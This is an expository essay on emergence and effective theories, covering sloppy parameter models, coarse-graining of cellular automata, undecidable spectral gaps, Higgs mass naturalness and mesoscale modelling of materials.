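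If the detector's error is 0.01, the two eigenvalues are about 3,600 and 13. The stiff combination is close to an average of the two rates, and the readings determine it to within 0.017. They determine the sloppy combination, which raises one rate and lowers the other, only to within 0.28. An experimenter who knows neither rate well can still predict the total at an hour and a half to within about 2%, because that prediction depends mostly on the stiff combination.

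When a model has more constants, the eigenvalues often spread over many powers of ten, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Such a model is called sloppy, a term that describes its constants rather than the quality of the work.

### Hopping particles and a partly hidden magnet

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies how this unevenness develops in two models from physics. In the first, particles start at one point on a line. Seven constants give the rates at which a particle stays where it is or moves one, two or three places left or right at each time step. The rates don't have to add up to one, so particles can also appear or disappear.

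If an observer counts the particles at each place after one step, they can measure each constant directly from the counts, and the seven eigenvalues are equal. After many steps, the eigenvalues change with the number of steps t as t^(3/2−n), where n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The table shows the effect of waiting 100 times as long.

| n | What the combination changes | Effect on its eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
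| 0 | The total number of particles | 1,000 times larger |
| 1 | The average position (drift) | 10 times larger |
| 2 | The width of the cloud (diffusion) | 10 times smaller |
| 3 | The lopsidedness of the cloud | 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | The weight of its tails | 100,000 times smaller |

The top three combinations are the constants of the diffusion equation. The equation can leave out the others because random hopping always spreads the particles, and the spread is always easier to see than the finer features of the cloud's shape. Two very different hopping rules therefore become indistinguishable if they have the same drift and the same spread per step. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn the bond angle of a water molecule by watching a speck diffuse through water, and knowing the angle wouldn't help predict the speck's large-scale motion.

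The second model was an Ising magnet at its critical temperature, on a grid of 64 by 64 spins. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 constants, one for the magnetic field and the rest for interactions between spins at various short distances. They then hid more and more spins and calculated how well the visible ones determined the original constants.

When every spin was visible, two eigenvalues were large and the rest clustered together. The large ones corresponded to the magnet's two relevant directions under the renormalisation group (RG), the magnetic field and the temperature. Hiding spins barely reduced these two eigenvalues, because the field and the temperature each affect patterns that extend across the whole grid. The other eigenvalues shrank quickly. According to the theory, the eigenvalue of a parameter combination with RG exponent y = −2 falls by a factor of 64 each time the spacing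 between visible spins doubles. The wide spread of eigenvalues therefore appears only when spins are hidden.

### Forty-eight constants in a cell

Biologists' models rarely have a grid to coarsen, but they are often sloppy too. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) reports the characteristic spread of eigenvalues in seventeen models of processes in cells. Machta and colleagues found similar spreads in models of radioactive decay and a neural network, some spanning a factor of ten billion or more. With a spread of ten billion, measuring the sloppiest combination of parameters as precisely as the stiffest would take ten billion times as much data.

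Later work extended the list to power grids, particle accelerators and the oxidation of packaged meat. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) reports that in many models with about ten constants, the largest eigenvalue is more than a million times the smallest. In ecology, *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) found that a standard model of competing species is also sloppy. That model has N(N+1) constants for N species, or 110 for ten species.

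The pattern has exceptions. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) reports a ratio of only about 100, so the data determine the stiffest parameter combination about ten times as precisely as the sloppiest. The data leave no combination in that model undetermined.

Sloppiness helps to explain how models with dozens of poorly known constants can predict anything. Scientists have good reason to distrust such models, because adjustable constants can be tuned to fit noise. Enrico Fermi once discouraged the physicist Freeman Dyson from pursuing a calculation with four adjustable constants, citing John von Neumann's joke that four were enough to fit an elephant. In a sloppy model, though, most of the extra constants hardly affect the predictions, so adjusting them fits little of the noise.

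One of the best-studied examples is a model of how a cell responds to growth factors, which has 48 constants. A biologist can fit these constants to measurements of the cell's overall behaviour and then predict the result of a new experiment. This works even if the fit leaves every constant uncertain, because the errors in different constants compensate for one another. Measuring the constants separately can work less well, since a large error in one important constant may spoil the prediction.

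### Smooth curves have few shapes

The eigenvalues alone don't prove that a model is simple, because they depend on how its constants are written. Changing the unit of one rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies the corresponding row and column of the matrix by 1,000 but leaves the predictions unchanged. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by studying the set of all predictions a model can make. Each choice of constants gives a list of predicted readings, which is a point in a space with one dimension per reading. Varying the constants traces out a surface called the model manifold.

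Distances on this surface don't depend on the units of the constants. In many models the surface resembles a ribbon, much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick, with further dimensions that are thinner still. If a dimension is thinner than the experimental error, measurements can't determine where along it the true model lies, so ignoring that dimension barely changes the predictions for those measurements.

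Quinn and colleagues review a mathematical explanation for models that predict smooth curves. Suppose a model predicts a quantity y at times between −T and T, and every possible prediction has the form

y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …,

with no coefficient larger than one in size and T less than one. Keeping only the first N terms gives an error of at most T^N/(1 − T). For T = 1/2 and N = 10, this is about 0.002. Ten numbers therefore determine the whole curve to that accuracy, whether the model has twenty constants or a thousand. Each further coefficient halves the largest possible error, which is why the ribbon's successive widths shrink by a roughly constant factor.

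This argument doesn't require a separation of scales. A model of a biochemical network remains sloppy even when researchers set all its reaction rates to one, which removes the obvious differences in speed. Near-decomposability can add to the spread of eigenvalues but isn't necessary for it.

The argument depends on so little about the system that it applies to a wrong model as well as a right one, provided both predict smooth curves over a limited range. In effect, the model interpolates between measurements, which is much easier than predicting what happens under new conditions. In the radioactive sample, decay rates of 1 and 1.2 give almost the same readings as two rates of 1.1 for the first three hours. By ten hours, the predicted amounts differ by about a third, because most of what remains is the slower-decaying substance.

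Predictions under new conditions can still succeed if they depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. According to *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), sloppy models often make such predictions well, such as how cells will respond to drug treatments unlike those used to fit the models. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee this success, so in these cases the model has probably captured something about how the cell works.

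The theorem also doesn't explain every sloppy model. The Ising model, for example, predicts probabilities for arrangements of spins, not a smooth curve with measurement errors around it. Comparing the cases from physics and from curve fitting, Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that "our explanations for the two seem completely different". They have no general explanation for models that predict probabilities, except for a special family that includes the Ising model. The 2024 study of parameter identifiability also describes why sloppiness is so common as an open question.

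### Removing one constant at a time

Researchers can also use the shape of the model manifold to build a simpler model. The manifold boundary approximation method starts at the best fit to the data and finds the sloppiest combination of constants. A computer then follows the shortest path across the surface in that direction until it reaches an edge, where some constants have typically gone to zero or infinity. The researcher works out what the model becomes in that limit, fits the result to the original model's behaviour, and repeats these steps.

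For example, a common formula gives the speed of an enzyme reaction as kx/(K + x), where x is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on. If K is much larger than any concentration in the experiment, the speed is close to (k/K)x. With K = 50 and x no greater than 1, the simpler formula is at most 2% too high. The edge of the surface is the limit in which k and K both become infinite while their ratio stays fixed, so the single constant k/K replaces k and K.

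The method reduced the growth-factor model from 29 equations and 48 constants to 6 equations and 12 constants, and the smaller model was no longer sloppy. Each new constant is an explicit combination of old ones, and one of them combines seven. These formulas are useful in drug design because a drug acts on a particular protein, and the formulas show which part of the cell's overall behaviour will change.

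Quinn and colleagues let a constant go to infinity whenever the data can't distinguish that from its actual value, even if the actual value is far from the limit. A better experiment can therefore make a discarded constant necessary again, even though the system hasn't changed. In physics, by contrast, a theorist usually drops a term because some ratio of scales is small.

The method also has practical limits. Finding the paths takes so much computation that the method has worked only for models with up to a few hundred constants. Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, points out that the method makes the best choice at each step, which doesn't guarantee that the final model is the best of its size. Some useful simplifications also don't lie at an edge. For example, the interaction between two spins can be positive or negative, so the natural simplification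 is to set it to zero, in the middle of its range.

*Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) raises a deeper problem with the geometric method, which had removed five constants from a model of an electrical generator, starting with the rotor's damping and inertia. The geometry doesn't explain why the simplified model should work or when it should fail. The calculation covers only one operating point, one starting condition and one period of observation. If a system has fast and slow processes, as a generator does, an analysis like Ando and Simon's can explain why a simplification works, but the geometric method doesn't use this difference in speed.

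### How much depends on the question

Sloppiness depends on the measurements as well as the model. Machta and colleagues note that there is no reason to expect even a systems biology model to be sloppy if each experiment targets a single constant. In 2010 Joshua Apgar and colleagues used the growth-factor model to show that well-chosen experiments could, in principle, determine all its constants. Some of the researchers who had developed the idea of sloppiness replied that this would take very many experiments.

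Data can still determine all the constants of a sloppy model well. The standard model of cosmology is sloppy when fitted to the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but the measurements are precise enough to determine every constant. The spread of eigenvalues describes how much better the data determine some combinations of constants than others. Whether a scientist can ignore the sloppy combinations also depends on how accurate the predictions need to be.

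The Fisher information matrix shows how the detailed model's predictions respond to the model's own constants. A biologist who concludes that a real cell is equally insensitive to some reaction rate must also assume that the model is right about what that reaction does. If the model leaves out a process that amplifies small differences in the rate, the matrix will not show the effect of that process.

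A wrong model may still predict well. The 2015 review gives the example of a model in which heat travels by random hops. The mechanism is wrong, but the model produces the correct equation for the flow of heat. The review also argues that the fitted constants in a biologist's model usually compensate for proteins and salts that the model omits. Replacing every fitted constant with its separately measured true value could therefore make the predictions worse.

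Freeborn describes sloppiness as an assumption that the data and the model contain redundancy. This is weaker than the 2015 review's claim that sloppiness is the underlying reason the universe is comprehensible. The smoothness theorem explains why many models can make only a few kinds of prediction, but not why any of those predictions match the world. Scientists also tend to study the overall behaviour of systems, which is where sloppiness appears, so a survey of their models does not fairly sample the questions anyone could ask about nature.

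Reductionists can point to the twelve constants of the smaller growth-factor model. The formulas that define these constants work as bridge laws, and finding them required the detailed model. But the smoothness theorem doesn't use the detailed model's description of proteins, so it gives little support to the claim that lower-level physics explains why simple models work.

Pluralists' best evidence is that biologists can find reliable relationships by experimenting on whole cells, without knowing the individual reaction rates. This supports the independence of biologists' methods, but it doesn't show that cells have their own laws in Fodor's stronger sense, because the simpler model can be derived from the more detailed one by taking limits.

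The pattern view gains the most, because the Fisher information matrix measures which information matters for a given set of predictions. In the hopping model, for example, an observer who wants to know where the particles will be after one step needs all seven constants. *A CRISP approach to QSP* (2025), which applies these methods to drug development, similarly treats a short model as a practical response to a specific question and not as a sign that biology is simple.

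## Whether the large scale can be predictable when the small scale is not

Conservation laws, weak links and compensating constants let people predict a system without following its details. Since the 1980s Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has argued that many systems allow no such shortcut. He calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can predict its state much faster than running it step by step. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing a calculation about as long. Wolfram thinks that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model. The idea is still central to his work, including his essay on biological form, *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026).

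An irreducible system can have a useful effective theory only if it is predictable at some scale. Cellular automata provide the best test of whether such predictability is possible, because they are simple enough for a computer to check every case.

### Rules for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once according to one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, called elementary, the cells form a row and each is either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading each rule's eight results as a binary number.

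| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Many cellular automaton rules soon settle down or repeat, but Rule 30 does neither. If it starts from a single 1, the column of values below that cell passes the standard tests of randomness. Nobody has proved whether the column ever repeats, according to *Rule 30* on the hobby project website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. Rule 110 produces moving shapes that collide and interact. It is also universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can if given a suitable starting row.

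Irreducibility is hard to define exactly. Working out in advance what short blocks of cells will do over several steps slightly speeds up the simulation of any automaton, so the definition should rule out only large speedups. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) points out that Wolfram gave no formal definition. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) adds that a system should still count as irreducible if the only other way to reach its state goes through steps very similar to its own. There are also few proofs of irreducibility. According to *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023), the claim that nobody can predict certain automata much faster than by running them, even with many processors in parallel, depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about computation.

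### Searching for a simpler rule

In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for predictable large-scale behaviour in automata that seem irreducible. Their paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, divides the row into blocks of N cells and uses a function P, called a projection, to replace each block with a single value. The shorter row has to meet the commuting condition, with N small steps counted as one large step. If f is the original rule and F the new one, then for every starting row a,

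P(fᴺ(a)) = F(P(a)),

where fᴺ means N steps of the original rule. In N steps, a cell can affect others no more than N cells away, so the future of each block depends only on that block and its two neighbours.

To find a projection that works, a computer runs the original rule for N steps on every arrangement of three neighbouring blocks of N cells. A projection works if any two arrangements that project to the same values also have results that project to the same value. If it fails, the researcher must try another projection or block size. There are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 ways to project the blocks onto 0 and 1, leaving out the two that give every block the same value. That is 14 for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven.

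Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every such projection for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a second method, which starts by merging two block states and merges more whenever the condition requires it. With the two methods they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some of the most complicated.

### From rule 146 to rule 128

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The simplified row follows rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous step.

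This works because, under rule 146, a block of three cells is all 1s after three steps only if that block and both its neighbours were all 1s at the start. Two neighbouring 1s can come only from 1111 or 1001. If they come from 1001, the cells on both sides of the pair become 0, so three 1s in a row can come only from five. Those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine, which fill the block and its two neighbours. In the following example, the two ends of the row are joined.

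| Steps of rule 146 | Cells in blocks of three | Simplified row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 010 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 001 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 101 010 | |
| 3 | 100 000 111 000 001 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Applying rule 128 once to the first simplified row gives the second directly.

The projection discards details that matter to the original automaton. Blocks such as 000 and 010 both count as 0, but replacing one with the other can change cells over a growing area. The simplified row stays the same because none of these changes affects which blocks are all 1s. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details relevant in their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

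Other details matter little. For blocks of six cells under rule 146, two pairs of arrangements are interchangeable in the long run, because any difference between them dies out after a few steps. Merging each pair reduces the number of block states from 64 to 62. With blocks of eleven cells, the same method eliminates 652 of the 2,048 states. These simplified automata keep all of rule 146's long-run behaviour, so they are as complicated as the original. To get simple behaviour from a complicated rule, a researcher has to discard details that do matter and leave some questions unanswered.

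In this case, rule 128 leaves most questions about rule 146 unanswered. If rule 146 starts from a random row, the chance that a particular block is all 1s is one in 512 after three steps and about one in 10¹⁹ after thirty. From then on, rule 128 correctly predicts that there are almost no solid blocks, but it predicts nothing about the random-looking pattern that fills the row. Israeli and Goldenfeld also had no proof that rule 146 is irreducible.

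Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, has a more useful coarse-graining, though it was never a candidate for irreducibility. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If a researcher divides the road into blocks of two cells and records only the number of cars in each, the blocks follow their own rule. This rule distinguishes empty road, moving traffic and jams, but ignores which cell of a half-full block contains the car.

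### How far the experiments go

Rule 110 is the only elementary rule for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility, and its simplest coarse-graining is trivial. No row produces the pattern 01010 under rule 110, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. If each block of five cells is replaced by 1 when it is 01010 and by 0 otherwise, the simplified row follows rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 at the first step and leaves it there. This law is always right, but it predicts only that 01010 will never appear after the start. Their other coarse-grainings of rule 110 discard only details that stop mattering, so the simplified systems are still irreducible.

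Israeli and Goldenfeld found a slightly better example in a universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, in which each cell has fourteen possible values. Albert and Culik had left part of the rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their values in those cases. Blocks of two cells then follow a four-valued rule in which nothing ever changes. This rule represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest of the computation.

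Israeli and Goldenfeld also showed that an irreducible automaton can have a nontrivial large-scale law. For example, each cell could hold a letter and a digit, with the letters following rule 110 and the digits following rule 128. Someone who looks only at the digits can predict them easily. This proves the claim, but only by pairing two unrelated systems.

Every attempt to coarse-grain sixteen of the elementary rules failed: rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the three equivalents of each obtained by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Rule 154 and its equivalents behave fairly regularly, so failure to find a coarse-graining isn't good evidence of irreducibility. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to check every projection from one elementary rule to another for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new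 coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the sixteen rules. They had no method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

Israeli and Goldenfeld expect almost every automaton to have a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The table of results for blocks of four cells has 4,096 entries and takes 16,384 bits to write out, but the original eight-bit rule determines all of it. A table with so little information is full of regularities, which make a working projection more likely. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a projection onto 0 and 1, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules with four values per cell. Tests on thousands of artificial rules showed the same trend, even when each projection had to divide the states equally, which excludes trivial cases like rule 110. But nobody has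 proved the general claim, and it doesn't guarantee that the resulting law will describe anything people want to know.

Irreducibility at the small scale doesn't rule out prediction at a larger one. Wolfram had already accepted that irreducible systems have some pockets of reducibility, which he considered superficial. The experiments show that such pockets are common among elementary rules, but the only example from a rule known to be irreducible is an extremely superficial law.

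### Magnets that compute

In the opposite case, people know exactly how the parts behave but can't calculate some property of the whole. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If someone can build a physical system whose large-scale behaviour depends on whether a program halts, no algorithm can predict that behaviour in every case.

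Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, did this with an infinite Ising lattice whose spins take the values 0 and 1. They designed the interactions so that the arrangement with the lowest energy records a computation. For example, three spins a, b and c with the energy

ab − 2ac − 2bc + 3c

have the lowest possible energy, zero, only when c is the logical AND of a and b. Gu and colleagues built blocks of spins for all the operations needed to run a cellular automaton, and repeated them across the grid. A magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge, which represent the automaton's starting row, and each further layer of blocks represents the next time step.

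The grid's magnetisation, the fraction of spins with the value 1, then depends on how many of the automaton's cells are 1 on average over all time. For a universal automaton, that average can depend on the result of a computation. Gu and colleagues added large blocks that are all 0s or all 1s depending on a cell's value, so that they dominate the total. They concluded that no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such grid from its interactions, and proved similar results for the correlations between distant spins. They argue that this strengthens Anderson's case against deriving everything from fundamental laws, and implies that large-scale laws about such properties must be logically independent of the small-scale interactions.

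The spectral gap is the difference between the two lowest energies of a quantum system. Materials with a gap have only short-range correlations, and the gap closes at a quantum phase transition. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) constructs a series of models on a square grid of quantum spins, one for each whole number n. In every model, the interactions are the same across the grid and involve only neighbours. The paper proves that the infinite grid has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal computer halts on input n, and no gap if the computer never halts.

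The lowest-energy state of such a grid can contain the whole history of a computation, and an extra term raises the energy if the computation halts. The increase from one computation is too small to matter on a large grid, so Cubitt and colleagues used a set of tiles that fit together only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of many sizes, and a copy of the computation runs along one edge of each. If the computation halts, it does so in every large enough square, so the extra energy grows with the area of the grid. This pushes a continuous band of energy levels upwards and leaves one separate state below it, which creates the gap.

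As such a grid gets larger, it can look gapless up to some size and then suddenly have a gap of 1. No algorithm can calculate that size for every model. Physicists often simulate small systems of increasing size and extrapolate to a large one. For these models, that method can fail without warning.

### Whether this refutes reductionism

Both results concern infinite grids. A finite grid of spins has a finite number of energy levels, and a computer with enough time and memory could calculate them all. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions a critic who concluded from this that the spectral gap result is meaningless. In response to the same objection, Gu and colleagues say that scientists understand real materials using ideas, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite systems.

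The critic goes too far, because the result shows that an infinite system can be a bad guide to a finite one, but this also weakens the reply. Physicists can use the infinite limit for phase transitions because they can estimate how closely a large finite magnet approaches it. No general method gives such an estimate for the undecidable models, so we may learn little about a real sample from the infinite grid.

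The theorems also concern whole families of systems. For any single value of n, the model either has a gap or doesn't, so a one-line program could print the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is. However, Cubitt and colleagues also show that for any consistent set of axioms for mathematics, there are individual models for which those axioms can neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists.

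Even in these cases the interactions determine the answer. If the computer halted on some input, running it until it stopped would prove this, and the existence of a gap would follow. So in any model where the axioms leave the question open, the computer never halts and there is no gap. Two infinite grids with the same interactions can't differ in whether they have a gap, so supervenience holds.

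The results refute a strong form of reductionism, on which anyone who knows the rules for the parts has a general method for calculating every property of the whole. Anderson had rejected something similar on the evidence of how scientists actually work, but in these idealised models the limit is mathematical, so no amount of ingenuity would remove it. The results also show that the phrase "follows in principle" is ambiguous when applied to weakly emergent behaviour. It can mean that the lower level determines the behaviour or that someone can derive the behaviour from the lower level. The interactions determine the gap, but it is not always possible to derive the gap from them. Most reductionists need only determination for their claim about what the world consists of. Nagel's account of reduction requires derivation, but only of the higher-level theory's laws, not of every fact about every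 system.

Undecidability results give pluralists less support than Gu and colleagues suggest. If a large-scale law gave the spectral gap in terms of quantities that physicists could calculate from the interactions, the law would provide an algorithm for finding the gap, which the theorem rules out. The renormalisation group doesn't avoid the problem either. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (2021) constructs a renormalisation procedure for the spectral gap models, and a computer can calculate each step efficiently. Every model approaches one of two fixed points, but no algorithm can determine which one in every case.

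It is also doubtful that any real material behaves like this. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and each site of the grid needs an enormous number of possible states. Physicists later extended the result to one-dimensional chains, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, proved that an arbitrarily small change to the chain's interactions can make the problem solvable. The chain construction relies on energy differences that shrink extremely fast as segments of the chain get longer. According to their formulas, with a disturbance of relative strength 10⁻³⁰⁰, one would need to check only chains of up to about ten sites. Nobody knows whether the two-dimensional models are equally fragile, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that such a simple change would work there.

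### Not knowing which variables will matter

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) shows that the choice of variables for an effective theory can also be undecidable. In the model, an observer wants to predict one visible digit. At each step, a separate process may replace it with a copy of one of infinitely many hidden digits. If the next three copies come from hidden digits 2, 5 and 2, the observer needs to know only those two hidden digits and the current visible digit. When the process works through the hidden digits in order, the observer can say in advance when each will matter. But if a universal computer chooses them, no algorithm can decide for every hidden digit whether the observer will ever need it.

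The observer can still calculate which digits are needed at any time. In a finite deterministic system the difficulty disappears in principle, because the system must eventually repeat itself and an exhaustive search will find every variable that ever matters. Palessandro adds that for a large system the search could take more time, memory or energy than anyone has.

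## When small-scale detail changes large-scale predictions

Undecidable models are artificial, but small-scale detail also affects predictions people want to make. It can change the value of a constant in particle physics, the strength of a steel beam, and the weather two weeks from now. In economics, a large-scale regularity can fail because people respond to a policy based on it.

### The mass of the Higgs boson

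Physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Using its mass, about 125 GeV, they can predict from the Standard Model how often it decays in each possible way. The mass becomes puzzling only when they ask how it could follow from a theory that holds at much higher energies.

Part of the Higgs boson's mass comes from quantum corrections, which are the effects of short-lived particles that it keeps producing and reabsorbing. The largest correction comes from top quarks. To calculate it, physicists add up the contributions from every momentum k that these quarks could have, up to the cutoff Λ. Spacetime has four dimensions, so the number of possibilities near a large momentum k grows as k³, while the contribution of each shrinks as 1/k². The total therefore grows as

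∫ k³ × (1/k²) dk = Λ²/2.

With the other constants included, the size of the correction to the squared mass is about (3y²/8π²)Λ², or 0.033Λ², where y ≈ 0.93 is the strength of the interaction between the Higgs and the top quark.

| Cutoff | Correction divided by the measured mass squared |
|---|---|
| 1,000 GeV | 2 |
| 10,000 GeV | 210 |
| 10¹⁶ GeV | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 10¹⁹ GeV | 2 × 10³² |

The last row is close to the Planck scale, where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become important. If the Standard Model remains valid up to that energy, something else must cancel almost the whole correction. Physicists often ignore the factor of 0.033 and give the required precision as (125/10¹⁹)², or about one part in 10³⁴. Franklin, following a textbook by Matthew Schwartz, puts the high-energy mass squared at (1 + 10⁻³⁴)Λ². Subtracting Λ² then gives the measured value.

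The electron avoids this problem because the theory would have an extra symmetry if the electron had no mass, and this forces every correction to be proportional to the electron's mass. The correction from electromagnetism then grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff, and even at 10¹⁹ GeV it is about 18% of the electron's mass. No symmetry of the Standard Model limits corrections to the Higgs boson's mass in this way. By power counting, the Higgs mass term has dimension two, so its relative importance quadruples each time the energy halves. A magnet's temperature is also relevant in this sense, but an experimenter can adjust it to reach the critical point, and nobody knows of anything that adjusts the Higgs mass.

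Some methods of calculation never produce a term in Λ², but they still give a correction proportional to M² for any heavy particle of mass M that interacts with the Higgs. If such particles exist, the problem is therefore real and not an artefact of the cutoff. If they don't, whether it is real depends on what gravity does at the Planck scale, which nobody knows.

Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles that would make the Higgs mass natural, without such a precise cancellation. In supersymmetry, for example, every known particle has a partner whose correction to the Higgs mass largely cancels the particle's own, provided the partner isn't too heavy. The collider has found no such particles so far. In simple versions of the theory, its experiments have ruled out partners of the top quark lighter than about 1,300 GeV and partners of the gluon lighter than about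 2,300 GeV. Heavier partners remain possible but would leave a larger correction to cancel. A cutoff of 10,000 GeV requires a cancellation of about one part in 200, which could happen by chance.

### Sensitive constants and insensitive motion

The philosopher Porter Williams thinks unnatural theories are troubling because they violate a "central dogma" of effective field theory, that physics at widely separated scales should decouple. Franklin replies that prediction requires only autonomy from microstates, which means that low-energy processes must not depend on what high-energy processes are doing, even if the constants at the two scales are sensitively related.

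An unnatural Higgs mass therefore prevents physicists only from calculating that mass without knowing the high-energy constants extremely precisely. Franklin adds that this sensitivity could even be useful, because a low-energy theory may then strongly constrain an undiscovered high-energy one.

Physicists also disagree about whether an unnatural constant needs an explanation. As Adlam reports, Sabine Hossenfelder argues that nobody knows where the constants come from, so nobody can say which values are improbable. David Wallace replies that naturalness matters to reductionists because, when they derive large-scale behaviour from small-scale laws, they usually assume that the constants and starting conditions are not finely tuned. If that assumption fails, the same laws can lead to a completely different kind of large-scale behaviour, and much of the explanation lies in the exact values.

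Adlam thinks this overstates the danger to the reductionist method, because physicists can measure the constants and put them into the derivation. The deeper worry is about whether scientists can trust their evidence, since they have to assume, for example, that the universe didn't begin in a state arranged to produce misleading records. If they accept fine arrangements in the constants, they need a reason to rule them out elsewhere. This worry is fair, but one unexplained constant is weak evidence that laboratory records are unreliable.

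### Could the large determine the small?

Adlam suggests reversing the order of explanation. Physicists normally start with small-scale constants and are surprised that they almost cancel. If the large-scale value is fundamental instead, the near-cancellation follows from it. Adlam applies this to the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe and presents a similar puzzle. Its measured value is tiny, although it seems to combine two much larger quantities. If the tiny value is fundamental, those two quantities have to almost cancel.

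The renormalisation group (RG) helps explain this, because physicists can often run it backwards. For example, they can measure the strong force at one energy and correctly predict its strength at higher energies. The one-dimensional Ising chain shows how this can work even though coarse-graining discards information. Coarse-graining loses the state of the chain, because nobody can recover which way the missing spins pointed, but it keeps the information about the law governing them. Someone who knows the interaction between every 32nd spin can undo the formula five times and recover the original interaction, K = 1.

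An obvious objection is that a large-scale theory may be missing terms or whole particles that matter at small scales. Fermi's theory contains no W boson, and nobody could find one by running the theory's single constant back to smaller scales. Adlam accepts that this is a serious practical obstacle but replies that a complete large-scale theory would include the tiny terms that physicists leave out. She adds that new terms can become important when moving to larger scales as well as to smaller ones.

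The objection about lost states is harder to dismiss. If many small-scale states correspond to the same large-scale state, the large-scale state depends on the small-scale state and not the reverse. Adlam replies that in quantum field theory the small-scale state is a quantum state, and physicists disagree about whether quantum states describe anything real. Adlam doesn't extend this argument to solids, because microscopes can show how the atoms in a solid are arranged.

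If the laws at each scale determine those at the other, the dependence runs both ways, but the large may still supervene on the small. To reject this usual picture, Adlam needs an account of what exists, and she sketches two. In one, a field has properties only relative to the system that interacts with it, at that system's energy. Since no system has infinite energy, the infinities at zero distance don't describe anything. The other builds on a proposal by the physicist Adrian Kent, in which most small-scale events happen only if something such as a detector magnifies them. Neither is yet a worked-out quantum field theory. Adlam also concedes that changing the starting point gains nothing if another fundamental constant then looks finely tuned.

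### Why steel needs a theory of its middle

For the Higgs boson, measuring one number is enough to work around the problem. Predicting how a steel beam behaves is difficult because its behavior depends on structures far larger than atoms but far smaller than the beam. A railway track that looks uniform contains tiny cracks, boundaries between crystal grains, and regions with different crystal structures.

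In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green argue that scientists should often start from this intermediate scale, or mesoscale, and work towards both smaller and larger scales. A model of a few atoms is too small to contain a grain boundary, and a model of a continuous beam is too coarse to show one. They borrow an argument from the physicist Julian Schwinger, who said in 1969 that a fundamental theory's role was to explain the few parameters of an intermediate theory, which is then used to describe the data.

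Simple averages can fail badly in such materials. Suppose a block is half conductor and half insulator, in thin layers, and the insulator carries heat 1% as well as the conductor. If heat flows along the layers, the block conducts 50.5% as well as the pure conductor. If heat flows across them, it all has to pass through the insulator, and the block conducts only 2% as well. A model that includes only the proportions of the two materials would predict the same conductivity in both cases.

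Engineers instead study a representative volume element, a sample large enough to be typical of the material but small compared with the whole object. They record the proportion of each component and how the components are arranged, for example by measuring the chance that two points a certain distance apart lie in the same component. From this they can sometimes calculate the properties of an imaginary uniform material that would behave the same way. This procedure, called homogenisation, explains why an equation for a uniform beam works for a beam that isn't uniform.

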